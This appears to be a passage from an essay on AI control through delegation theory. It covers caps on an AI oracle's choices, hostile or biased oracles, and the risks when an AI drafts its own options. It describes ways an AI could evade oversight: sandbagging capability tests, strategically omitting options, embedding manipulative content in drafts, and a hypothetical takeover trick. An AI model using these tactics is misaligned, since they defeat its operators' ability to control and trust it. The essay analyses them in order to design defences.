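With a larger bias, the best list can include an option that is never the right answer. An oracle that wants to give 60 mg too much would choose 100 mg over 0 for every patient. But if the doctors offer 10 and 111 mg, it gives 10 mg to the patients who need nothing, since 10 is slightly closer than 111 to the 60 mg it wants for them. The others get 111 mg. Every patient gets a slightly wrong dose, but the two groups now get different doses. Anesi and Seidmann suggest that academic tenure may work this way, with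 a university making its dean offer good candidates overly generous terms so that she will prefer to dismiss the bad ones.

They also show that a large enough increase in bias leaves fewer options on the best list. As the number of possible right answers grows, the best list approaches Holmström's unbroken range.

Ball and Gao give another reason to leave a gap in the options, which applies when the agent has to work to find the answer. If the agent's bias is small, the principal should leave out the actions around the one the agent would choose without investigating. For example, if an AI tends to answer "50 mg" when it hasn't studied a patient's records, removing doses near 50 mg makes guessing less attractive. This helps only if the AI would rather avoid the work but also cares about the result.

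### Projects the operators can't see

Doses lie on a scale, and the doctors can list them all. A research funder may know only what makes a project acceptable, while the AI knows which projects are feasible. In Armstrong and Vickers's 2010 model, the principal can check the project the agent chooses but can't see which others were available. *Algorithmic Delegated Choice* (2025), a reading list on the subject, credits them with the first delegation model in which the agent chooses between separate projects.

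Their main result is that the principal should forbid some projects that are worth having. They began with a regulator that decides which mergers to allow. If it allows every merger that benefits society overall, a company with two such mergers available will propose the more profitable one, even if the other would benefit society more. A stricter rule that also protects consumers may force the company to propose the better merger. But the regulator will then block a beneficial merger that fails the stricter rule, even when the company has no alternative.

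Suppose each feasible research project is worth between −50 and 50 points to the funder, with every value equally likely. The AI picks whichever permitted project it likes best, and its preferences are unrelated to this value. If only one project is feasible, the funder should permit anything worth more than zero. If ten are feasible, that rule yields 25 points on average. Permitting only projects worth at least 29 points raises the average to about 36, even though nothing qualifies 9% of the time. Armstrong and Vickers prove, under fairly general conditions, that the funder should permit a smaller share of projects when the AI has more to choose from.

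They also find that the principal should set a higher standard for projects that benefit the agent more. Operators can rarely apply this rule to an AI, because they don't know what it gains from each option. In another version of the model, the agent must search for projects, and the principal may permit some slightly bad ones to make the search worthwhile.

A principal can get some protection without knowing the agent's aims. *Improved Downward-Closed Delegation Bounds* (2026) describes a result by Kleinberg and Kleinberg that a suitable rule guarantees the principal, on average, half of what it would get by seeing every item's value and taking the best. A fixed menu based only on the distribution of the items' values to the principal can achieve this, and no fixed menu can guarantee more. But the model assumes that no item has negative value for the principal, so the guarantee does not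 cover a harmful option that the operators have missed.

The principal in these models can describe what it would permit. In *Optimal Delegation and Information Transmission under Limited Awareness*, Auster and Pavoni instead study an agent who knows of options the principal has never thought of. The next section covers that problem.

### When nobody knows what the AI wants

Classic models of delegation assume that whoever delegates a decision knows the agent's bias. *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (2025) argues that this is unrealistic for AI. It concludes that delegating every decision requires nearly perfect alignment, but that delegating only particular kinds of decision can be reasonable with less. Operators can delegate selectively in this way by writing a separate list of options for each question.

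Bergemann, Koh and Morris (2026), in *Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control*, extend the dose model to an AI whose bias is uncertain. If no possible bias is larger than the resulting cap, the best cap is

*c* = 1 − √(mean² + variance),

where the mean and variance describe the operators' beliefs about *b*. Suppose the doctors think the bias is equally likely to be 0.1 or 0.5. The mean is still 0.3, but the best cap falls from 70 to 64 mg, because large errors matter disproportionately. The expected loss is about 0.057 with this cap and 0.13 with no limit, so a cap is still worthwhile when the operators have only a rough idea of the bias.

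Offering the oracle a choice of lists to discover its bias doesn't help the doctors in this model, because the more biased oracle would take whichever list allowed higher doses. Tanner (2018), in *Optimal Delegation under Unknown Bias*, shows that whether a choice helps depends on how much the principal dislikes large errors. A principal who minds them less can gain by offering one list of moderate options and another with low and high options but nothing in between. The less biased agent takes the second list because it sometimes wants the low options.

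Testing the AI first may not help either. If more capable AIs are also more biased, operators would like to give them lower caps, but a capable AI can deliberately do badly on the test to get a higher one. Bergemann and colleagues show that operators then do no better than if they gave every AI the same cap. If more capable AIs are less biased, testing works, because a weak AI can't get a higher cap by faking ability.

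If the doctors don't know the direction of the bias, and the oracle is equally likely to favor 30 mg too much or 30 mg too little, they can permit only doses from 30 to 70 mg. The expected loss is still 0.054, because each limit affects only one of the two kinds of oracle. If the oracle turns out to have no bias, the limits raise the loss from zero to 0.018.

Eight different drugs have no such order, so the doctors can't just remove the two ends of the list. If the oracle favours one manufacturer's drugs, leaving off the strongest drug won't help. The doctors would have to guess the oracle's motive before deciding what to remove. If the options vary along several scales, such as dose and length of treatment, *Prior-Free Delegation* (2026) shows that setting separate limits on each scale can be the best protection against the worst case, provided that the aims on each scale are independent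 and similar enough in form.

*Delegation without Priors* (2026), like that paper, drops the assumption that the principal knows how likely each situation is. It finds that the principal should always permit some default actions and use a lottery to decide whether to permit more. The lottery limits how often the agent can use the extra actions, which would always be available if they were on a fixed list.

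Limits can also cause problems when the AI is loyal. *When Is Delegated Play Truthful?* (2026) considers guardrails on an AI that reports information on someone's behalf. Suppose a rule reduces any recommended dose above 70 mg to 70 mg, and a patient needs 90 mg. If some false report would still get the patient 90 mg, a loyal AI has a reason to lie. If no report would, the patient can't get the right dose. The paper proves that any guardrail that changes the result of an honest report has at least one of these problems, and a fixed list always has the second.

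### An AI that may be hostile

A bias of 30 mg is a mild disagreement. In *Friend or Foe*, Fudenberg and Liang (2025) consider a designer who can't tell whether an AI wants to help or to do as much harm as possible. In their example, a risky treatment helps 40% of patients. The designer gains a point for treating someone who needs it and loses one for treating someone who doesn't. Without further information, the best policy is to treat nobody, which scores zero.

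The AI can see a characteristic that divides patients into groups of 40% and 60%. Everyone in the smaller group needs treatment, and nobody in the larger group does. In the best case, the AI reports this and the designer's average score is 0.4. In the worst case, the AI reports that two-thirds of the larger group need treatment and nobody in the smaller group does. This lie agrees with the known total, because two-thirds of 60% is 40%. The designer then treats the larger group and scores −0.6. If these were the only two possibilities, the designer would need to be more than 60% sure that the AI was friendly before following its advice.

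Fudenberg and Liang's remedy is to limit how many patients the AI can affect. If 25% of patients need treatment and the AI sees only a characteristic that separates 1% of patients from the rest, it can cause at most 1% to be treated wrongly. This restricts the AI's information instead of its options, but doctors using a list can do something similar by giving most patients a standard treatment and following the AI's choice for only a few.

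This works for harms that increase with the number of patients, but a single choice can cause a catastrophe. In the dose model, the largest possible loss is 1, only 12 times the loss from giving everyone 50 mg, so averages are a reasonable guide. Suppose the doctors are considering a ninth treatment that would save 20 more lives on average. They think there is a 1% chance that the oracle is hostile and a 0.1% chance that the treatment has a danger they missed, which a hostile oracle would exploit. If the danger could kill 10,000 people, the expected harm is a tenth of a life, and they should add the treatment. If the treatment is a modified virus that could spread and kill 100 million, the expected harm is 1,000 lives.

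*Toward a Science of Intent* (2026) proposes a rule for AI agents that takes this into account. An agent may take an action only if the action is likely enough to meet the operators' requirements, and more severe actions must be more likely to meet them. The doctors in the example could add the virus to the list only if they put the chance of a missed danger below one in 50,000. Nobody can estimate a chance that small by reading a description of a treatment, so the doctors should leave the virus off, however promising it looks.

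## May the AI help to write its own options?

In Yudkowsky's dialogue about a theorem-proving AI, Bob calls the machine useless because his colleagues spend most of their time working out which theorems they want. So Alice asks whether it could also suggest theorems, and perhaps even show them the form of a "tiling agent", an AI that can build successors that keep its goals.

That would make the machine useful again, but it alarms Bob. An AI that outlines a framework for building other AIs could slip in a decision-theory trick that later lets it take over. Alice has given it "a rich output channel" and many ways to influence how people design AI. A verifier could still confirm that every suggested theorem was true, but it couldn't show why the AI had suggested those theorems and not others.

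The doctors treating the new disease face the same temptation. If none of them has thought of the treatment that works, an AI that has read most of the medical literature might add it to their list in seconds.

### How much a draft can carry

An AI that chooses one of 100 options written by people can send at most 6.6 bits. Suppose it writes the 100 options instead, at 50 words each, and the operators read them all. Ordinary prose carries about six bits a word, but an AI that is free to pick unusual words and details could reach roughly ten. The operators then take in up to

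100 × 50 × 10 = 50,000 bits,

which is about 7,500 times as much. They receive all of it before anyone chooses anything, and they can't unread an option they reject. A false claim or a persuasive argument can influence them from a rejected draft as easily as from an accepted one.

Restricting the form of the drafts helps a great deal. Suppose the AI may only name eight drugs from the national list of 2,000, and a program alphabetizes the names before anyone sees them. The shortlist then carries about 72 bits of information. The doctors have eight drugs to vet, possibly including one they had forgotten, and the AI can't add any argument. It also can't propose a new drug or an operation.

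The table compares five ways of dividing the work, assuming 100 options of 50 words each. People vet the options in each case, with or without help from an AI.

| Who drafts | Who chooses | What the AIs can send |
|---|---|---|
| People | A strong AI | Under 7 bits |
| A strong AI | The same AI | About 50,000 bits |
| A weaker AI | A strong AI | Under 7 bits from the strong AI, 50,000 from the weaker one |
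| An AI that predicts what people would write | People or an AI | Up to 50,000 bits |
| Several AIs | People | About 50,000 bits between them |

### What people leave out on purpose

Human authors have an advantage that a count of bits doesn't measure. In one of his entries in *Contest*, Wei Dai proposed an oracle that predicts how someone would respond to candidate messages written by people. He argued this was safer than training an AI to find effective messages by trial and error, because people would avoid candidates with bad side effects, such as psychological harm to the recipient.

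The same is true of treatments. No doctor would list a drug that clears the infection by destroying the patient's immune system, and most wouldn't notice they had ruled it out. An AI that drafts whatever scores well doesn't make such exclusions by habit, so the operators would have to write each one into the score or catch the bad options in vetting.

Another entrant offered two versions of the same idea. In the first, an oracle predicts the finished text of a book or screenplay meant to raise public support for life-extension research. In the second, people write several screenplays and a low-bandwidth oracle ranks them by expected impact. The entrant thought the second version would remove the risk of subversive messages but might produce a less effective film. A ranking of five screenplays carries about seven bits, while a single 20,000-word screenplay could carry 200,000 bits.

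### One AI that drafts and chooses

The simplest arrangement is to let the same AI write the list and pick from it. The AI is then no longer limited to options people thought of, so if it knows of a ninth treatment, it can write it down and choose it. But the safety argument for the low-bandwidth oracle no longer holds, because it depended on people having written every member of *L*. If Armstrong and O'Rourke's *e*, the answer that would get the AI released, fits into 50 words, the AI can make it the first draft on the list, and the operators have to read it to reject it.

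Several of the scoring rules also stop working if the AI writes its own options. An AI rewarded under Armstrong's rank rule can write seven useless treatments and one that cures 5% of patients, then choose the last one and score 1. Comparing its choice with a random draw from its own list has the same flaw. The operators would have to reward the result itself, such as the number of patients cured, or make the random draw from a list that people wrote.

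### A weaker AI as the author

Operators could ask a weaker AI to draft the options and use the strong one only to choose among them. They would then read long texts only from a system that they understand better and that is less able to plan a deception. The strong AI could still add a lot, because it might recognise a good idea that the weaker one had produced without any sign of knowing its worth. Bansal and colleagues' test had this form, with models judging ideas that AI had written.

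The drawback is that the list is now limited to options the weaker AI can think of. The weaker AI may also be less independent than it looks. AI companies increasingly train models on other models' output, so if the strong AI produced some of the weaker one's training data, the operators can't be sure that the strong AI had no influence on the list.

One contest entry uses capable oracles both to write the options and to choose among them. In the first round, three counterfactual oracles each draft an international agreement with a goal such as reducing the risk of nuclear war or deaths from starvation. In the second round, a low-bandwidth oracle picks the agreement most likely to achieve its goal. The oracle that wrote the winning draft gets a reward, and the one that chose it is scored on the agreement's results or on a third party's forecast of them. The entrant suspected that this design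 used more oracles than the contest's rules allowed.

Competition gives each drafter a reason to write an agreement that would work, because the second oracle loses if it picks one that fails. However, the choice carries only 1.6 bits, while a treaty of 5,000 words could carry 50,000 bits. A harmful clause that had no effect on the stated goal would not reduce either oracle's reward. The reward is also a problem, because a counterfactual oracle should earn it only from answers that nobody reads, and governments would have to read the winning draft before signing it.

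### Predicting what people would have written

A counterfactual oracle can draft the options more safely if its task is to predict a list that people would write. Suppose the doctors want the list that 12 specialists would produce in a week. In one case out of a hundred, picked at random, nobody sees the oracle's prediction. The specialists write their list, and a program scores the prediction by how closely it matches. In the other 99 cases, the doctors use the prediction and the specialists don't have to write anything. Only the hidden predictions are scored, so the oracle can't raise its score by influencing its readers.

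Wei Dai entered this idea in an oracle contest as a way to speed up research. His oracle would predict the best posts on a forum for AI safety researchers, and he thought this fairly safe because people would see something close to what they would have written themselves. He won the prize for the counterfactual design, and Armstrong wrote in *Results of $1,000 Oracle contest!* that the best suggestions of this kind had the oracle report what people would have achieved if they had done the work.

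Participants found several weaknesses. The oracle might learn to fool the program that measures similarity. Another AI might write some of the future posts to manipulate their readers, and an accurate prediction would then deliver its message early. (Wei Dai suggested predicting a private forum instead.) A list that matches what people would write also has the same gaps, so if all 12 specialists would miss the ninth treatment, the predicted list will omit it too.

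The oracle could instead predict what people would conclude after much longer thought. In Arbital's *Safe AI from question-answering*, Paul Christiano describes an AI that makes each yes-or-no decision by asking what its user would decide after thinking about the situation at great length. The imagined user might grow smarter, develop new branches of science or examine every possible consequence. That user could think of treatments that no living doctor would.

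But nobody can carry out this deliberation, so nobody can check the prediction or train the AI on real examples. Christiano noted that the imagined user's experience would be so unlike ordinary life that they might decide they were in a simulation and behave erratically. He still thought the scheme was more likely to succeed than to fail dangerously, and that if it failed, it would probably be useless rather than dangerous.

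### Letting people choose

The AI can also write the options and leave the choice to people. In *The Open Agency Model*, Drexler recommends a version of this for large tasks such as building a factory or developing a drug. Several AI models propose plans, and other models criticise and compare them. People use those criticisms to choose a plan, and they discard most of the proposals. Different systems then carry out the plan in small steps, each with its own budget and deadline.

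Drexler's case for this is that no single AI plans, decides and acts. A model that wanted to gain power would have to write its scheme into a plan that others could read, and operators could reject any plan that a model explained badly. He separates the roles without assuming that the models are weak, so a very capable model could fill any of them.

Commenters objected that human decisions might be too slow to stop a hostile AI, and that the system as a whole could push for larger budgets even if every component behaved well. One doubted that the proposal's details added much beyond giving an organisation some AI tools. Another replied that AI could do most of the evaluation, and that operators could put each question to 10 or 20 models and look for disagreement. That would multiply the computing needed but make it harder for one model to lie.

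For an untrusted AI, the main difficulty is still the amount of text. If critics narrow 100 plans of 50 words each to three, people read up to 1,500 bits instead of 50,000. But the critics then largely determine what people can choose. They can pick three plans from 100 in 161,700 ways, so their selection alone carries about 17 bits. A critic that favours one plan can also pair it with two poor ones.

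### Who asks the questions

Letting an AI draft the question gives it more influence still. One contest entrant proposed asking the oracle for an ordered list of questions to ask it, arguing that only the oracle knows what it knows. Another participant objected that a hostile oracle would use the list to make people more vulnerable in later episodes. The rule that each episode stands alone is meant to prevent this, but an oracle that sets the next question gets around it.

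Bengio and colleagues' non-agentic design, which they call Scientist AI, leaves this job to people. One part of the system generates theories to explain the data, and the other answers questions by estimating probabilities that account for uncertainty in the theories. The AI may find an explanation that nobody has thought of, but it has no goals that would lead it to pursue its own questions.

The doctors could ask the system how likely each of their eight treatments is to cure a patient, but they would still have to think of the eight. Bengio and colleagues also suggest using the system as a guardrail that estimates the chance of harm from each action another AI proposes. People write that question once, in advance, and also have to decide how much risk is too much.

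### Misleading by omission

Vetting an AI's list can catch the bad options on it but can't reveal good ones that the AI left out. Auster and Pavoni work out when an agent gains by leaving options out. They add an earlier stage to the delegation problem from the previous section. The principal can now permit only actions she can name, and the agent knows of more actions than she does.

1. The agent tells the principal about some actions, in addition to those she already knows.
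2. She decides which of the actions she now knows to permit.
3. The agent learns the facts of the case and picks a permitted action.
4. Both receive the results.

Suppose many drugs treat a disease, with strengths spread along a scale. The best strength for each patient is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 100, and the AI wants to give every patient a drug 30 points too strong. Doctors who knew every drug would permit strengths up to 70, for the same reason they capped the dose at 70 mg.

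If the doctors already know the drug at 70, the AI gains nothing by hiding other drugs, because the doctors will permit nothing stronger. If they don't know it, the AI does better by hiding some of the others. Auster and Pavoni prove that concealment helps the AI exactly when the doctors don't know that drug, whenever a simple cap would be the best rule for a fully informed principal.

In this example, the AI should hide every drug with a strength between about 45 and 95. The doctors would like to stop at 70, but they have to choose between stopping at 45, which leaves the sickest patients badly undertreated, and also permitting the drug at 95. These two choices are equally good for them, and the model assumes that they then choose the one the AI prefers. (The AI could make them strictly prefer permitting the stronger drug by revealing one slightly below 95.) The AI loses the drugs between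 45 and 70, but it can give the drug at 95 to 60% of patients.

The losses below use the same squared errors as the dose example, with strength 100 counted as 1.

| What the doctors know at first | What the AI hides | Doctors' loss | AI's loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| The drug at 70 | Nothing | 0.054 | 0.072 |
| A drug at 60, but none nearer to 70 | Drugs between 60 and 80 | 0.057 | 0.042 |
| No drug between 45 and 95 | Drugs between 45 and 95 | 0.078 | 0.025 |

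Doctors who ignored the AI and gave everyone a drug of strength 50 would lose 0.083, so the concealment removes about four-fifths of the benefit they would get from the AI's knowledge. Yet every drug on the list is real and every description may be accurate, so doctors could check the entries one by one and find nothing wrong.

In the middle row, a single moderate drug that the doctors thought of themselves nearly eliminates their extra loss, because the AI can no longer limit them to a choice between a drug that is too weak and one that is too strong. People should therefore write their own list before they see the AI's, and look hardest for options near the limit they would like to set. An AI with a larger bias also hides a wider range of options, so a list with only mild and drastic options is a warning sign.

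Some evidence suggests that human advisers behave this way. Auster and Pavoni surveyed about 1,400 Italian retail investors for an earlier paper and found that those who knew less about finance reported being offered fewer products, and perceived those products as more extreme. This fits the theory, though a novice might find the same product more extreme than an expert would.

The result depends on how the doctors write their rules. If they listed only forbidden drugs, the AI would have no reason to tell them about any others, since it could use whatever they hadn't heard of. If the doctors suspected that moderate drugs exist, they could permit "any drug up to strength 70" without naming each one. The AI would then gain much less by hiding the moderate drugs, but the rule would also permit drugs that nobody had vetted.

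Auster and Pavoni also consider letting the agent request an unlisted action once it knows the facts of the case. Under their conditions this helps the principal, who can always refuse, but it also gives the agent a reason to reveal less at the start. An oracle that could make such requests would again be writing its own answers.

### How good the drafts are

An AI with no wish to hide anything may still write a poor list. For *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?* (2024), 79 researchers reviewed ideas for language research without knowing who had written them, and they judged the AI's ideas more novel than the experts'. The same team then tested whether the ideas worked. As Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025), in *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, report, 43 researchers each carried out an idea assigned to them at random, spending about 100 hours on it, and other experts reviewed the results. The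 average scores, out of ten, were:

| | Effectiveness, as an idea | Effectiveness, once carried out | Overall, as an idea | Overall, once carried out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experts' ideas | 4.8 | 4.8 | 4.6 | 4.0 |
| AI's ideas | 6.0 | 4.1 | 5.4 | 3.4 |

The AI's ideas scored higher as proposals but slightly lower once they were carried out. With so few projects, chance could explain the final difference between the two groups, but it is unlikely to explain why the AI's scores fell so much further. The AI was Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from 2024, so the size of the gap is weak evidence about today's best models.

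An AI can make up for weaker drafts by writing more of them. If we take the final scores at face value, the AI's ideas were on average about 0.4 standard deviations worse than the experts'. In the normal model, a perfect oracle would then need about 23 of the AI's ideas to do as well as it would with ten of the experts'. Writing the extra options takes little work, but the operators have to vet 13 more of them.

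Newer models still have trouble with the details of a plan. In *IdeaTaste*, Zhong, Xu and colleagues (2026) had six models write more than 90,000 research proposals based on papers published up to the end of 2025. They compared the proposals with what researchers in the same four fields published in 2026. The proposals matched the ideas in those papers only 18% as well as the papers matched one another. They came much closer in their choice of problems than in their methods. Some of that gap is natural, because two papers on the same problem often use different methods.

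An unusual proposal could still be a good idea that researchers had missed, so Zhong and colleagues asked 11 reviewers to rate 192 documents without knowing their source. On a 100-point scale, the AI's proposals scored four points below the published papers for presentation and 20 below for their chance of success. Proposals that resembled no human paper scored 26 points below on that last measure. The comparison favors the papers, since they describe projects that researchers had thought worth finishing. It also left out the strongest current models. One of the six models tested, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, scored higher than the papers for soundness and contribution but lower for feasibility and success.

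### Many drafts of the same idea

The calculation with 23 drafts assumes that they are all different. Three Wharton researchers, Lennart Meincke, Gideon Nave and Christian Terwiesch, reanalysed experiments in which people had invented things with or without ChatGPT. Their main finding was that ChatGPT could improve individual ideas but made the whole set less varied, according to the Mack Institute's *New in Nature*. In one task, people invented a toy using a brick and a fan. Among those who used ChatGPT, 94% of ideas shared a concept with another idea, and nine people independently chose the name "Build-a-Breeze Castle", according to Axios' *Study: ChatGPT's creativity gap* (2025). All the ideas from people working without AI were unique, Penn Today reports.

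Repetition wastes the operators' time. If 100 drafts contain only 20 distinct ideas, a perfect oracle's gain falls from 2.51 standard deviations to 1.87, but the operators still have to read all 100 drafts to find the repeats.

The experiments used GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, but newer models still have the problem. In *IdeaTaste*, making the set of proposals up to 17 times larger brought it only slightly closer to the human papers. *AI Research Agents Narrow Scientific Exploration* (2026) found that AI-generated ideas covered 28.5% of the keywords that became prominent in their field the next year, compared with 36.5% for human papers that built on the same earlier work.

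The AI's omissions matter mainly if they include good ideas. In *Good human thinking populates AI's semantic blind spots*, Moon, Johnson and colleagues (2026) tested whether they do, using college admissions essays, unusual uses for everyday objects and solutions to a personal problem. They measured how far each human response was from the ideas an AI typically produced. For a brick, both AI and people tend to suggest building things or weighing things down, but one person suggested crushing it to make dye.

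Responses far from the AI's were at least as good as the others on all nine measures of quality and better on five. For example, the essays furthest from the AI's received higher ratings for creativity, and their writers had slightly better test scores and college grades. An operator who relies on AI drafts will therefore lose some good options as well as bad ones.

The usual remedies help only partly. Meincke advises people to start with their own ideas and then try several AI models, as Knowledge at Wharton reports. Starting with one's own ideas has better support than using several models. The gaps remained when Moon and colleagues pooled the answers of 66 models, and also when people worked with GPT-4, whose ideas presumably influenced theirs. If people write alone first, their ideas are on the list before the AI can influence them.

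### Vetting what an AI has written

Experts find it hard to decide which drafts to keep. Si and colleagues compared each idea's scores before and after someone tried it, and in most cases the correlation was weak. The AI ideas that reviewers first found most exciting tended to turn out less exciting than the rest. Experts who cut a long AI list to ten by reading it may therefore throw away some of the best options.

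Vetters may also fail to notice that the list is narrow, because someone who rates each draft separately can approve many variations on one idea. In the human responses Moon and colleagues studied, ideas that looked more original tended to add something new. In the AI's responses, this connection was weak or absent, so an idea could score high for creativity while repeating what the AI had already written many times.

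Another AI used to vet the options makes errors of its own. *HindSight* (2026) compared AI judges' ratings of research ideas with the later impact of similar real research, and found that the judges overvalued ideas that merely sounded novel. *Ideation Arena* (2026) had active researchers make more than 6,000 comparisons of AI-generated ideas. The 14 models it tested as judges often disagreed with the researchers, especially about feasibility.

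A good average score can hide such errors, as a study of AI-written test questions shows. In *Orchestrating LLM Agents for Scientific Research*, Yuan An (2026) had two small AI models write about 1,000 multiple-choice mathematics questions each, modelled on real questions from the SAT, an American college entrance exam. The same two models then graded all the questions on 24 criteria. Their own questions scored slightly higher on average than the official ones, but were equivalent to them on only 9 to 12 of the criteria, depending on the judge and the method of comparison. The AI-written questions had good grammar and clear answer options, but were weaker in how deeply they tested a skill and whether they had the intended difficulty.

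No students took the questions and no human experts graded them, so the study is weak evidence about their quality. It is better evidence about how using an AI changes the work. An spent little time writing questions and a lot of time specifying what the AI should produce, designing checks, and recovering from errors. Doctors who let an AI draft their list should expect a similar change. They save hours of thinking of drugs, but they need time to look up the ones they have never heard of.

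### Assistants that offer choices

People already let AI draft options for everyday decisions. Drexler notes that this is common and gives travel planning as an example. Someone who asks an AI assistant where to go on holiday usually gets several suggestions, perhaps asks for more, and picks one. This works well enough when the person can recognise a good suggestion, a bad one does little harm, and nobody has reason to think the AI favours a particular destination.

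Assistants are less helpful when the user brings their own short list. *Desired behaviour for AI advising humans on important decisions* (2026), an exploratory note from the research organisation Forethought, tested ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini on invented cases. In one, the head of an AI company asks whether to pause development after the safety team finds worrying behaviour it can't explain. The assistants mostly analysed the situation in detail and rarely questioned how the user was making the decision.

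Forethought proposes that advisers should help people see alternatives they have missed. In its model answer, the adviser points out that the company has more options than pausing or continuing. It could pause for 90 days with clear criteria for resuming, publish its findings, or ask its rivals directly whether they would pause too. Under the draft guidelines, the adviser should do this more readily when the stakes are high and the user's view of the options is narrow. It should be open about raising something the user didn't ask about, and hold back when the user would find the addition preachy or irrelevant.

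The note's author spent only a couple of days on it and calls its conclusions very tentative. The proposal addresses a weakness, since people who write lists seldom notice what is missing, but it also gives the adviser the power that Auster and Pavoni describe, to choose which options to mention. An AI that wanted the company to continue could mention a permanent shutdown and leave out the 90-day pause, which would make continuing look like the moderate choice.

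Operators can get some of this help without letting the AI they distrust write the list. The doctors could write their own lists separately, pool them, and only then ask an ordinary assistant which drugs they have overlooked. If the assistant may answer only with names from the national list, it sends about 30 bits to add three drugs to the existing eight. The doctors vet the three additions as they vetted the rest, and the strong oracle sees only the finished list of 11.
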